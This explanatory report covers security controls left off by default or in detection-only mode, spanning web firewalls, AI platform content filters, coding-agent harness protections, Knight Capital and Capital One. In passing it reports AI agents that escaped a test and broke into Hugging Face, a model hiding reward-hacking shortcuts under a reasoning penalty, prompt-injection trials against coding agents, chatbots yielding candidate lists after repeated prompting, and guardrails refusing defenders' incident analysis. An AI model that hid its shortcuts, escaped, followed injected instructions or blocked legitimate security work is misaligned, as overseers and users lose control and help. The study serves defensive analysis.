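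Staff took 18 minutes to find the component that caused the outage, and a ticket already recorded the change. Missed attacks are rarely that easy to trace. However, Graham-Cumming does not blame the engineer, and lists 11 causes that contributed to the outage or slowed the response. Staff have less reason to fear switching to enforcing mode when their organisation treats mistakes this way.

A control in detection-only mode doesn't wrongly block requests, but the organisation still bears the cost and risk of running it. Releasing the control in stages reduces that risk in both detection-only and blocking mode.

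### When a guardrail blocks the defender

Wrongly blocking a request can do much more harm during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial providers' interfaces, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands.

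The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers, so the log never left the company. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The refusals therefore seem to have done limited damage in this case, but a smaller company might not have had the hardware or expertise to switch.

A more accurate classifier might not have helped, because an attacker and someone investigating the attack can send the same text. The provider needs to know who is asking. Harmful requests should also be much rarer among vetted security staff than among the general public, so a larger share of the staff requests that the classifier flags will be harmless, and blocking is less likely to be worthwhile.

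Some providers now treat the two groups differently. After the incident, Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the guardrails. In October 2026, Google gave vetted defenders access to its Gemini 4 Argon model without guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). On a support page, Anthropic describes several levels of access for approved security work but warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, argues in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that companies should not rely on such exceptions. He advises them to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

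Ordinary users also run into false positives. SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about the coding tool Claude Code refusing apparently harmless requests. Complaints alone don't reveal the false positive rate, since nobody knows how many harmless requests went through.

Blocking many harmless requests can still be the right choice if a missed harmful one could be disastrous. At a precision of 1%, blocking is worthwhile when missing a harmful request does more than 99 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, and help with a serious cyberattack could easily exceed that. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic widened the band of borderline requests that its classifiers block, accepting more false positives to be more confident of catching harmful requests. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

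### The case for watching without acting

A separate argument for detecting problems without acting on them applies in AI training, where acting on a warning sign can make the sign disappear while the problem remains.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use a second model to monitor this text for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and that even a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

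In one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model whenever it wrote about taking a shortcut. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to explain why the company avoids penalising written reasoning.

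The total number of shortcuts also appears to have risen. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run. If that figure and the shares describe the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

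In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This evidence is from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Penalties of this kind are not always counterproductive, since in the OpenAI work, including the monitor in the training objective produced more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was light.

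A penalty in training changes the model and favours whatever reasoning the monitor fails to flag. If a monitor instead blocks a deployed agent from deleting a database, it protects the database without changing the model's parameters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using monitors to stop an agent before it can cause harm as a core approach.

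The Google result is therefore a reason for developers to be careful about what they train on, and it doesn't justify leaving a deployed agent's monitor in detection-only mode. However, if a developer later uses the record of blocked actions to train the next model, and penalises the reasoning that led to them, the new model may learn to leave that reasoning out.

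## Default settings that stay as they were shipped

An organisation that leaves a filter in detection-only mode has usually at least considered blocking, but often nobody there has made a decision about a default setting. The vendor picked a value, the product worked, and no one looked at the setting again. For more than half of the settings in one commercial storage system, fewer than 1% of customers had changed the default. Of the security mechanisms that researchers could confirm in AI coding tools, about half are off until the user turns them on. Some of these have almost no downside, but vendors have a good reason to ship others turned off, because turning them on made agents fail many more of their tasks' requirements in tests.

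### Why people keep defaults

In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues compared users' settings with the defaults in three products. A storage company gave them the settings of every customer running one version of its system, many thousands in all. They also collected 168 configuration files for the web server Apache and 260 for the database MySQL that people had posted online. Many of those people were asking for help, so they may not be typical.

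| Product | Settings studied | Changed by more than half of users | Changed by fewer than 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 412 | 25 (6.1%) | 223 (54.1%) |
| Apache | 90 | 15 (16.7%) | 28 (31.1%) |
| MySQL | 221 | 22 (10.0%) | 110 (49.8%) |

Good defaults would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that anyone came to harm. But Xu and colleagues also examined problems users had reported with these products and with Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. They knew the user's settings for 332 configuration errors, and 137 of these (41%) arose because the user had wrongly kept a default. The share ranged from 17.5% for Apache to 53.3% for MySQL. In one case, users left Hadoop's data in the default location, a temporary folder, and lost it when about a dozen machines restarted.

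These cases all come from people who reported a problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often a default is wrong. The errors weren't confined to settings that customers rarely change. In the storage system, only about 3% of the wrongly kept defaults were for settings that fewer than 5% of customers had changed.

People keep defaults partly because there are so many settings. MySQL had 461 at the time, and its manual ran to 3,989 pages. The storage company added almost 14 settings with each release and removed fewer than two. Many users don't know that the setting they need exists. Between 17% and 49% of the reported problems, depending on the product, were about finding or setting the right one. Most of the storage customers' administrators were professionals, and newer users may struggle more. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) points out that cloud computing has brought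 in many administrators with little expertise or interest in the work, while the usual way to configure a server is still to edit a text file written for people who understand every entry.

Inertia also keeps safety controls switched off. According to Xu and colleagues, users tend to keep whatever settings work the first time they run the software, and they more often change settings whose effect they can see. A product usually runs well with a protection switched off, and the user sees no difference until an attack succeeds.

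Finally, people can reasonably take a default as the vendor's advice, and sometimes it is. Google's *Safety settings*, the manual page for the Gemini API's content filters, tells developers that the default suits most uses and that they should change it only if their application consistently requires it. The adjustable filters are now off by default. An earlier version of the page gave almost the same advice when the default was to block content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A developer who followed the advice would have had the filters on under the old default and off under the new one.

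### What happens when a vendor reverses a default

When the safe setting is the default, owners who never change their settings are protected. Since 2023, Amazon has by default blocked public access to new storage buckets, the containers in which its cloud customers keep files. An owner who wants to publish a bucket's contents must first remove the block, so a single mistaken permission no longer exposes them. The change did not apply to existing buckets, so it did not protect those already exposed by mistake.

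According to its old documentation, Google applied "Block some" to every category a developer hadn't set. It has reversed that default only for Gemini 2.5 and later models, where it applies no adjustable filter to those categories. A developer who moved an application from the old default to a current model could therefore lose the filters without changing any safety settings.

Microsoft has changed one of its defaults the other way. Its default protections now include detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An older Microsoft manual page, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, lists this detection as off by default. Neither reversal shows by itself whether harmful output rose or fell, since the models changed over the same period.

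### Default filters on three AI platforms

Developers who build on another company's model get that company's default filters unless they change them. The three large platforms below have quite different defaults:

| | Gemini API | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, at medium severity and above; filters for jailbreaks and protected material | No Bedrock guardrail |
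| Off by default | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks | Filter for attacks hidden in documents | All guardrail filters, until the customer sets them up |
| Label-only mode | Restricted on Google Cloud | Needs Microsoft's approval for the four main harms | Open to any customer |
| Who can change the filters | Any developer, but nobody can turn off the core protections | Any customer can change the thresholds, but turning off the main filters needs approval | The customer |

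Google's *Safety and content filters*, a manual for its cloud customers, says that the off setting neither blocks anything nor returns any ratings. A separate setting returns ratings without blocking, but not every customer can use it. Customers without access have no easy way to measure what a filter would block before they turn it on. One code example on the same page still labels medium blocking as the default, so a developer who trusted it would wrongly think the filters were on.

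Google leaves the filters off on the grounds that its models are now safe enough by themselves. This may be right for most requests, because the model still won't answer everything when the filters are off. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the protections that nobody can disable also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. But a separate filter is most useful when the model's own judgement has failed, and the default removes that second check for the adjustable categories.

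Azure customers have to do more to weaken their protection. Microsoft lets all of them adjust the severity at which the main filters block content, but only "managed customers" can apply to turn those filters off, and its documentation says it is not currently possible to become one. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* applies the same approval rule to a mode that labels content without blocking it. The protection still has gaps. An older version of the documentation lists the filter for indirect attacks, which arrive inside material such as documents, as off by default, and the current defaults for text models don't include it. Ordinary customers can also delete controls other than the four main filters.

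Amazon Bedrock applies no guardrails until the customer configures them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the usual steps: the customer creates a guardrail, chooses its filters, and gives its identifier and version when calling a model. An organisation can also enforce a guardrail across its accounts, so that it applies even if a developer forgets to include it. Even an enforced guardrail may not block harmful content, because AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a "Detect" option, which takes no action and reports what it found in a trace.

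### What coding agents ship with

The most detailed evidence on AI defaults concerns coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 coding-agent harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed, as they stood at the end of August 2026. It checked each for ten mechanisms, such as limits on network access, lists of forbidden commands and a read-only mode.

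Three AI models and two researchers separately rated all 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, using official documentation and, where available, source code. A rating stood if at least three of the five raters agreed, and researchers settled the remaining 18 pairs by reviewing the evidence. The results were:

| Rating | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Implemented, but off until the user turns it on | 109 |
| On by default, and the user can turn it off | 64 |
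| On by default, with no option to turn it off | 32 |
| Absent | 83 |
| Unresolved | 112 |

Of the 205 implementations that the raters confirmed, 109 (53%) were opt-in. This slightly overstates the problem because one of the ten mechanisms, auto-approval, lets an agent act without asking the user, so off is its safe setting. Auto-approval accounts for 26 of the 109 opt-in implementations. Among the other nine mechanisms, 83 of 175 implementations (47%) were opt-in. Four harnesses shipped with auto-approval on. Including those four, 87 of the 205 implementations (42%) shipped in the less protective setting.

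Audit logging, which records an agent's actions but doesn't block them, was on by default in 20 of the 22 harnesses that had it. Read-only mode, which prevents lasting changes, was off by default in 30 of 31.

The raters could not settle 53% of the pairs for closed products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. If five raters with the documentation can't determine whether a protection exists or is on, a customer probably can't either.

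### What changing the settings does

Zhu and colleagues then ran 2,500 trials to see what the mechanisms do. They chose six open-source harnesses with few missing or unresolved mechanisms: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same AI model, GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks with planted attacks. Automatic checks recorded which of the user's requirements the agent met and which of the attacker's aims it carried out. "Task success" and "attack success" below are shares of those checks, not of trials.

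Turning on auto-approval had the largest effect. It raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and task success from 77.1% to 95.4%. Task success rose by more than 30 percentage points in gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, but changed by between −0.8 and 2.3 points in the other three. In Gemini CLI, task success rose by 2.3 points, while attack success rose from 3% to 100%.

With auto-approval off, a second AI model decided whether to approve the agent's requests. This makes the comparison consistent, but a person may approve requests more readily than that model did. The comparison also leaves out what users probably like most about auto-approval, which is not having to wait for the next question. Requiring approval didn't always help much. In Codex CLI, attack success was 82% even with the second model reviewing requests.

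The table below gives the average results for mechanisms that restrict the agent. The second column shows how many of the harnesses with each mechanism leave it off by default. Some counts omit a few pairs on which the original raters had no majority.

| Mechanism | Opt-in | Attack success, off → on | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 30 of 31 | 8.3% → 0.8% | −34.0 |
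| List of allowed commands | 16 of 17 | 98.1% → 50.0% | −1.5 |
| Network isolation | 11 of 15 | 57.1% → 0.8% | −24.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | 9 of 21 | 41.7% → 1.3% | +5.2 |
| Permissions for external tools | 7 of 29 | 82.2% → 54.2% | +0.5 |
| Limits on file locations | 4 of 18 | 95.0% → 46.9% | +0.3 |
| Restrictions on untrusted projects | 2 of 13 | 75.3% → 40.3% | −20.0 |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them by overall strength. Only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without the read-only mechanism, so there was little room for it to reduce that number. The 20-point loss in the last row came from Gemini CLI, which didn't start in projects marked as untrusted. The other four harnesses in that comparison had no loss.

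A mechanism that is on by default may still protect very little, even though an inventory of defaults would count it as a protection. Limits on file locations reduced attack success to zero in Codex CLI and gptme, but in the other four harnesses attack success was still at least 90% with the limits on. Two of those four give the user no way to turn the limits off. gptme also has a permanent list of forbidden commands, yet its attack success was 40%, about the same as in other harnesses with their lists switched off.

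### Whether developers need different settings

Vendors argue that no single setting suits every customer. Google's example is a developer writing video game dialogue, who may want to allow more content that a filter rates as dangerous. If their administrator permits it, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant can turn off the filter for harmful content for work such as content moderation, investigations and legal review. A firm that analyses injuries for court cases could hardly work with a filter that blocked every description of violence. In its instructions for protecting agents, Microsoft writes that guardrails should be tailored to each agent, "not applied as a single default".

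The trials support this argument for the two mechanisms that interfered most with the agents' work. When Zhu and colleagues turned on network isolation, the agents passed 162 fewer task checks, 161 of which required the network. On local code, they passed 436 of 480 checks, down from 437. Most failures in read-only mode were on tasks that required the agent to save changes, which the mode is meant to prevent. Someone who only wants an agent to explain code could use read-only mode with little loss, but it would be a poor default for a tool that people buy to write code.

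Network isolation is a closer call. In the trials every task contained an attack, whereas in ordinary work most tasks contain none. Suppose that one task in 1,000 does, and that the trial results otherwise carry over. By the same reasoning as for a web filter, a restriction is worthwhile if

*0.001 × fall in attack success × harm of a successful attack > fall in task success × cost of a failed requirement*

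For network isolation to be worthwhile, a successful attack has to be about 435 times as harmful as a failed requirement. The ratio is about 4,500 for read-only mode, 280 for requiring approval, and only 32 for a list of allowed commands. Stolen passwords or a deleted database could easily be 435 times as bad as a failed download, which the developer would often notice and fix within minutes. Isolation could therefore be a sensible default if the harness made it easy to allow the connections a project needs. If attacks are ten times rarer, though, the required ratios are ten times higher.

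The list of allowed commands is off by default in 16 of 17 harnesses. This is understandable because somebody has to write the list, and a vendor doesn't know which commands a project uses. The loss from using a list is only 1.5 points if the list suits the task. With a poor list, agents would fail or ask for approval more often.

Leaving lists of forbidden commands off, as 9 of 21 harnesses do, is harder to justify. A vendor can identify some destructive commands in advance, and task success rose 5 points in the trials when these lists were on. Users shouldn't expect that gain on tasks without an attack, because it came partly from blocking attacks that would have spoiled the agent's legitimate work. Even without the gain, a short list would have little downside, though it would catch fewer attacks than a list chosen for a particular test.

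The measured drawbacks explain only some of the opt-in defaults. They also don't show that a vendor has to choose between a protective default and freedom for its customers. Microsoft argues for tailoring but still gives every model a default guardrail, which customers can't edit but can replace with their own. It estimates that each point where a guardrail checks content adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it advises customers to start with restrictive settings and relax them after testing. The approval rule for turning off the main filters is a more serious drawback, since a customer with a legitimate need may be unable to qualify.

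### Rules that developers write in prose

The argument for tailoring also assumes that customers who need a stricter setting will find it and turn it on. The storage customers' behaviour gives little reason to expect this. Other vendors have made the same assumption, including the cloud data company Snowflake, which left an extra login protection optional. With coding agents, a developer can also write a rule in plain English and believe that this has changed a setting.

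Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers can write instructions such as "never commit secrets". The model interprets these instructions and usually tries to follow them. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as permission rules, that can block an action whatever the model decides. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 CLAUDE.md files, collected from public projects in August 2026, to see how many of their security instructions had a matching built-in control.

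An AI classifier identified 870 security rules and found a matching control for 16.6% of them. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 lines from the files. When a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions, only an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a match. Under a looser standard applied by one of the practitioners, the figure was 14.3%. The strict figure is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether a control can enforce a rule as written, but the looser figure is still informative because a control that covers half a rule can be useful.

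A permission rule can block a particular command by name, because the harness checks each command before running it. No built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets", because none of them scans commits for passwords. Rules that depend on circumstances, such as publishing software only when a release is due, are also hard to express as permissions.

These percentages cover only the rules that the method found. In a sample of files that one practitioner read in full, it found about two thirds of the security rules. Most of the projects were new and many were obscure, so established companies may do better. A rule without a built-in control may still hold, because the team may have written its own check or the model may follow the rule as written.

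Yan suggests that agent platforms show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advice. Zhu and colleagues similarly want harnesses to display the security settings actually in force. Without such a display, even a developer whose rule has a matching control can easily think the rule is enforced when it isn't. Writing the rule doesn't turn the control on, and Claude Code doesn't show that the setting is still at its default.

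## Controls that differ from one instance to the next

A company with 200 servers has to get the same setting right 200 times and keep it right while staff change the servers for other reasons. If each server has a 99% chance of having the right setting, the chance that they all do is about 13%. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital missed one server out of eight and lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. A similar problem arises with AI models that people can reach through an app, a website or a developer interface.

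### How instances drift apart

Most drift starts with a change somebody made for a good reason. Suppose a company runs 200 servers, each with its own WAF, and in January every WAF is in enforcing mode.

Suppose the web application firewall (WAF) on a payment server starts blocking customers, and an engineer switches it to detection-only mode. That may well be the right decision at the time, but the change applies only to that server, and the written policy still lists its WAF as enforcing. Once the complaints stop, nobody has a reason to check the server again.

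If nine of 200 servers are down for maintenance when the security team sends out new rules, the update reaches only 191, and someone has to remember to update the rest. Staged releases make a forgotten server harder to spot, because the servers are supposed to differ for a while. Some changes never reach older instances, such as Amazon's default block on public access to storage buckets.

Exceptions can also outlast their purpose. If a supplier's software keeps triggering the WAF on one server, a company might exempt that server for 30 days while the supplier fixes the problem. If the 30-day limit exists only in an email, the exemption continues until someone removes it, and it can become permanent, just as a trial of detection-only mode can.

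Other servers never had the right setting. A product team in a hurry may open its own cloud account instead of using the company's standard template. If the company buys a smaller firm, it also gets that firm's servers, with different products and different rules about what to block. If it pays a contractor to run a service, it may be unable to see the settings and have to rely on the contract.

These servers are especially easy to miss because they may not be in the inventory. If 198 of the 200 listed servers have the right setting, the company can truthfully report 99% compliance. If it also has ten unlisted servers with no WAF, the real figure is 198 out of 210, or 94%. Checking every listed server would reveal the engineer's change from March but none of those ten.

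### Why 99% is not enough

If each of *n* instances has the right setting with probability *p*, and mistakes on different instances are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

*pⁿ*

For 200 instances at 99%, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance falls quickly as the number of instances grows:

| Instances | All correct at 99% each | All correct at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
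| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

For a 95% chance that all 200 are right, each one would need about a 99.97% chance of being right. Nobody is likely to reach that by setting up servers more carefully.

Fixing mistakes sooner is more promising. Suppose one server in 100 drifts each month and staff take a month on average to notice and repair it. About 1% of the servers are wrong at any moment, which gives the 13% chance above that all 200 are right. Halving the number of servers that drift would raise that chance to 37%. Repairing each server within a day would raise it to about 94%, even if servers drifted as often as before. This is the main argument for software that looks for drift automatically.

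The 87% chance of at least one unprotected server assumes that servers are misconfigured independently of one another. A company that configures every server from one template will tend to get them all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, the template has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, so is every server. Average compliance is still 99%, but the chance of at least one unprotected server falls to 1%. When that failure does happen, it exposes all 200 servers. Most companies are probably somewhere in between, with a template that covers most servers and some exceptions.

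If two of the 200 servers are unprotected, average compliance is 99%, and a harmful request that arrives at a random server has a 1% chance of meeting no protection. An attacker looking for a gap can try more than one:

| Servers the attacker tries | Chance of finding an unprotected one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 200 | 100% |

Trying all 200 servers is realistic, because attackers can automate the search. They need to reach only one unprotected server, so the average across servers is a poor measure of the company's protection against them. If the company raises the probability that each server is protected from 98% to 99%, the expected number of unprotected servers halves from four to two, but the chance that an attacker who tries them all will find a way in falls only from 98% to 87%.

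An unprotected server doesn't always lead to a breach, because it may hold nothing of value or another control may stop the attacker. But an attacker can use an unimportant server to reach an important one. A compliance average gives every server the same weight, so managers would learn more from a list of the unprotected servers and what each connects to.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. On August 1, 2012, SMARS sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

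The trouble began with an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Power Peg would no longer stop when the original order was filled, but this was harmless as long as nobody turned it on.

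In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The staged release probably gave little warning of the mistake, because the exchange's program did not start until August 1.

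That morning seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning.

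While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made things worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg too. All eight servers now behaved the same way, so a tool that only compared them with one another would have found less drift than before. To detect the fault, Knight needed to compare each server with a record of what it was supposed to be running.

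Knight had received a warning before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about other orders for the same program. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. Calling the recipients negligent would be harsh, since nobody had told them that such an email might need an urgent response.

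#### Controls that could not stop the orders

Knight had many other controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS, and the fault was inside SMARS. No control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. One control limited the price of an order, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 orders.

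The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen raised no automatic alarms and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. When trading was heavy, the screen also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

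Knight had reviewed its controls the year before to comply with a new SEC rule for brokers with direct access to the markets. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the regular reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

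An earlier accident had also given Knight a reason to check its other systems. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A repair like this can widen the differences between systems, because only the system that failed gets a new safeguard.

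The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the losses, which is plausible. If a technician gets each server right 99% of the time, there is about an 8% chance of at least one mistake among eight servers. If a second person catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the chance falls to less than 1%. With 200 servers, the same check would raise the chance that all are right from 13% to 82%, so about 18% of releases would still contain a mistake.

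An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have been a better safeguard against mistakes that nobody had foreseen. It could have worked without anyone identifying the faulty server or the cause of the fault, as long as every order had to pass through it. A shared control like this makes differences between instances less dangerous, but if it fails, all of them lose its protection.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

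### One AI model with several entrances

An AI model can be available in several ways. Most people use an app or website run by the company that made the model. Other companies build their own products on the model through a developer interface, usually called an API. Safeguards that come from the model's training should be present in all of these products. Safeguards that the model's maker has built into its own app, such as default instructions or links to official information, may be missing elsewhere.

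For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that by October 2026 the company had connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a service that compiles voting rules and deadlines with the help of election officials. This could make ChatGPT's answers more reliable without changing the underlying model. A voter using another company's app built on the same model would benefit only if that app had a similar connection.

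Differences between access points became a point of dispute shortly before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services using questions people commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

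Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report in which Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used an API. In the same report, IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web and found them comparable.

Both statements can be true. Some safeguards may have been inactive on the API, but their absence may have had little effect on the answers to these questions. A safeguard against political persuasion, for instance, wouldn't correct a wrong registration deadline. If so, Anthropic's explanation accounts for little of the error rate, and people using the website were about as likely to get a wrong answer.

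The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers were compared. If the website's safeguards reduced Claude's errors from one answer in three to one in four, chance could easily hide the difference in a comparison of 100 answers from each interface. The testers would need nearly 500 answers from each to detect it reliably, or somewhat fewer if they asked both the same questions. IFPG's comparison therefore makes it unlikely that the website was far more accurate, but a modest difference is still possible. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by publishing which safeguards were missing and how the website did on the same questions.

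Testing a model through its API can still be useful even if the API has fewer safeguards. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test, in 2024, in which expert raters judged about half of several models' answers inaccurate. Meta dismissed testing through an API as meaningless, and the testers replied that voters use the same models through other companies' apps. An API test is a poor guide to what people see in the developer's own app, but it may be the best available guide to what they see in a product with no added safeguards.

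A safeguard can also differ between users of the same app. NPR asked five chatbots for voting advice in New York races while posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Someone who tested only as the independent would have concluded that all five refusals were reliable. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

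NPR's test was small, and such requests seem to be rare. In a sample from one week in September, Anthropic found them in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The company also objected that Claude's two lists only matched candidates to criteria in the prompts. It has since updated the default instructions on its website, Claude.ai, to improve Claude's answers to requests for voting advice. Updating the website's instructions doesn't by itself change the apps that other companies have built on the model.

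Coverage can also vary within an AI company, where staff sometimes run models for research without the safeguards of released products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models on one internal channel, the Responses API, was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% of internal traffic on its coding tool Codex (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*).

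## Cloud breaches in which a control was present

Investigations of large breaches often reveal what state a control was in when the attacker got past it. Capital One's firewall was misconfigured in 2019 and had access to far more data than it needed. The public record doesn't support popular accounts that the firewall was only logging attacks. Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic in 2017, but an expired certificate had stopped it from doing so months before the attack. In 2024, attackers got into Snowflake customer accounts that didn't use the second login step Snowflake offered. The common claim that most breaches are misconfigurations can be true only if "misconfiguration" also covers missing updates and weak logins.

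### A firewall with too much access

Capital One, a large US bank, kept credit card applications in storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million people, 6 million of them in Canada. Martini (2019) set out the FBI's case against her in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*. A "firewall misconfiguration" let her commands reach one of the bank's servers, and from there she obtained the credentials of an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role". That account could list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from some of them.

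In cloud computing, a role is an identity that software uses, with a set of permissions attached. *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (Krebs on Security, 2019) cites an unnamed source close to the investigation, who said that the firewall was ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall (WAF), and that its role could list and read the files in any storage bucket. A WAF has to read incoming requests, but it probably doesn't need to read old credit card applications.

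The bank had therefore both misconfigured the firewall and given the role overly broad permissions. With narrower permissions, the same firewall fault might have exposed little or nothing.

Excessive permissions are easy to miss because everything runs normally, whereas when a role has too little access, something stops working and people complain. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) gives Capital One as an example of a mistake that went unnoticed until a breach.

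### Whether the firewall was in detection-only mode

None of the main accounts of the theft describes a firewall in detection-only mode. Martini mentions a misconfiguration but no mode. Neto, Madnick and colleagues, in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, reconstruct the theft step by step and describe a WAF whose settings let it relay commands it should have refused. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* also blames a misconfigured WAF. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, and its *Consent Order* (2020) criticises "certain network security controls" without naming a firewall.

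The popular account, that Capital One's web application firewall (WAF) was in detection-only mode, could still be right, because a WAF can be in that mode and also have a bad setting. Much of the evidence came out in a lawsuit that never reached trial. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022), the customers' lawyers reviewed more than 350,000 documents from Capital One and Amazon before the bank agreed to a $190 million settlement. The two sides also fought over thousands of documents that Capital One considered privileged because of its dealings with bank examiners, and some of these may record which mode the firewall was in.

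Enforcing mode alone might not have stopped the attack. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, pointed out that ModSecurity's default rules did not cover this type of attack. Capital One would also have needed a suitable rule.

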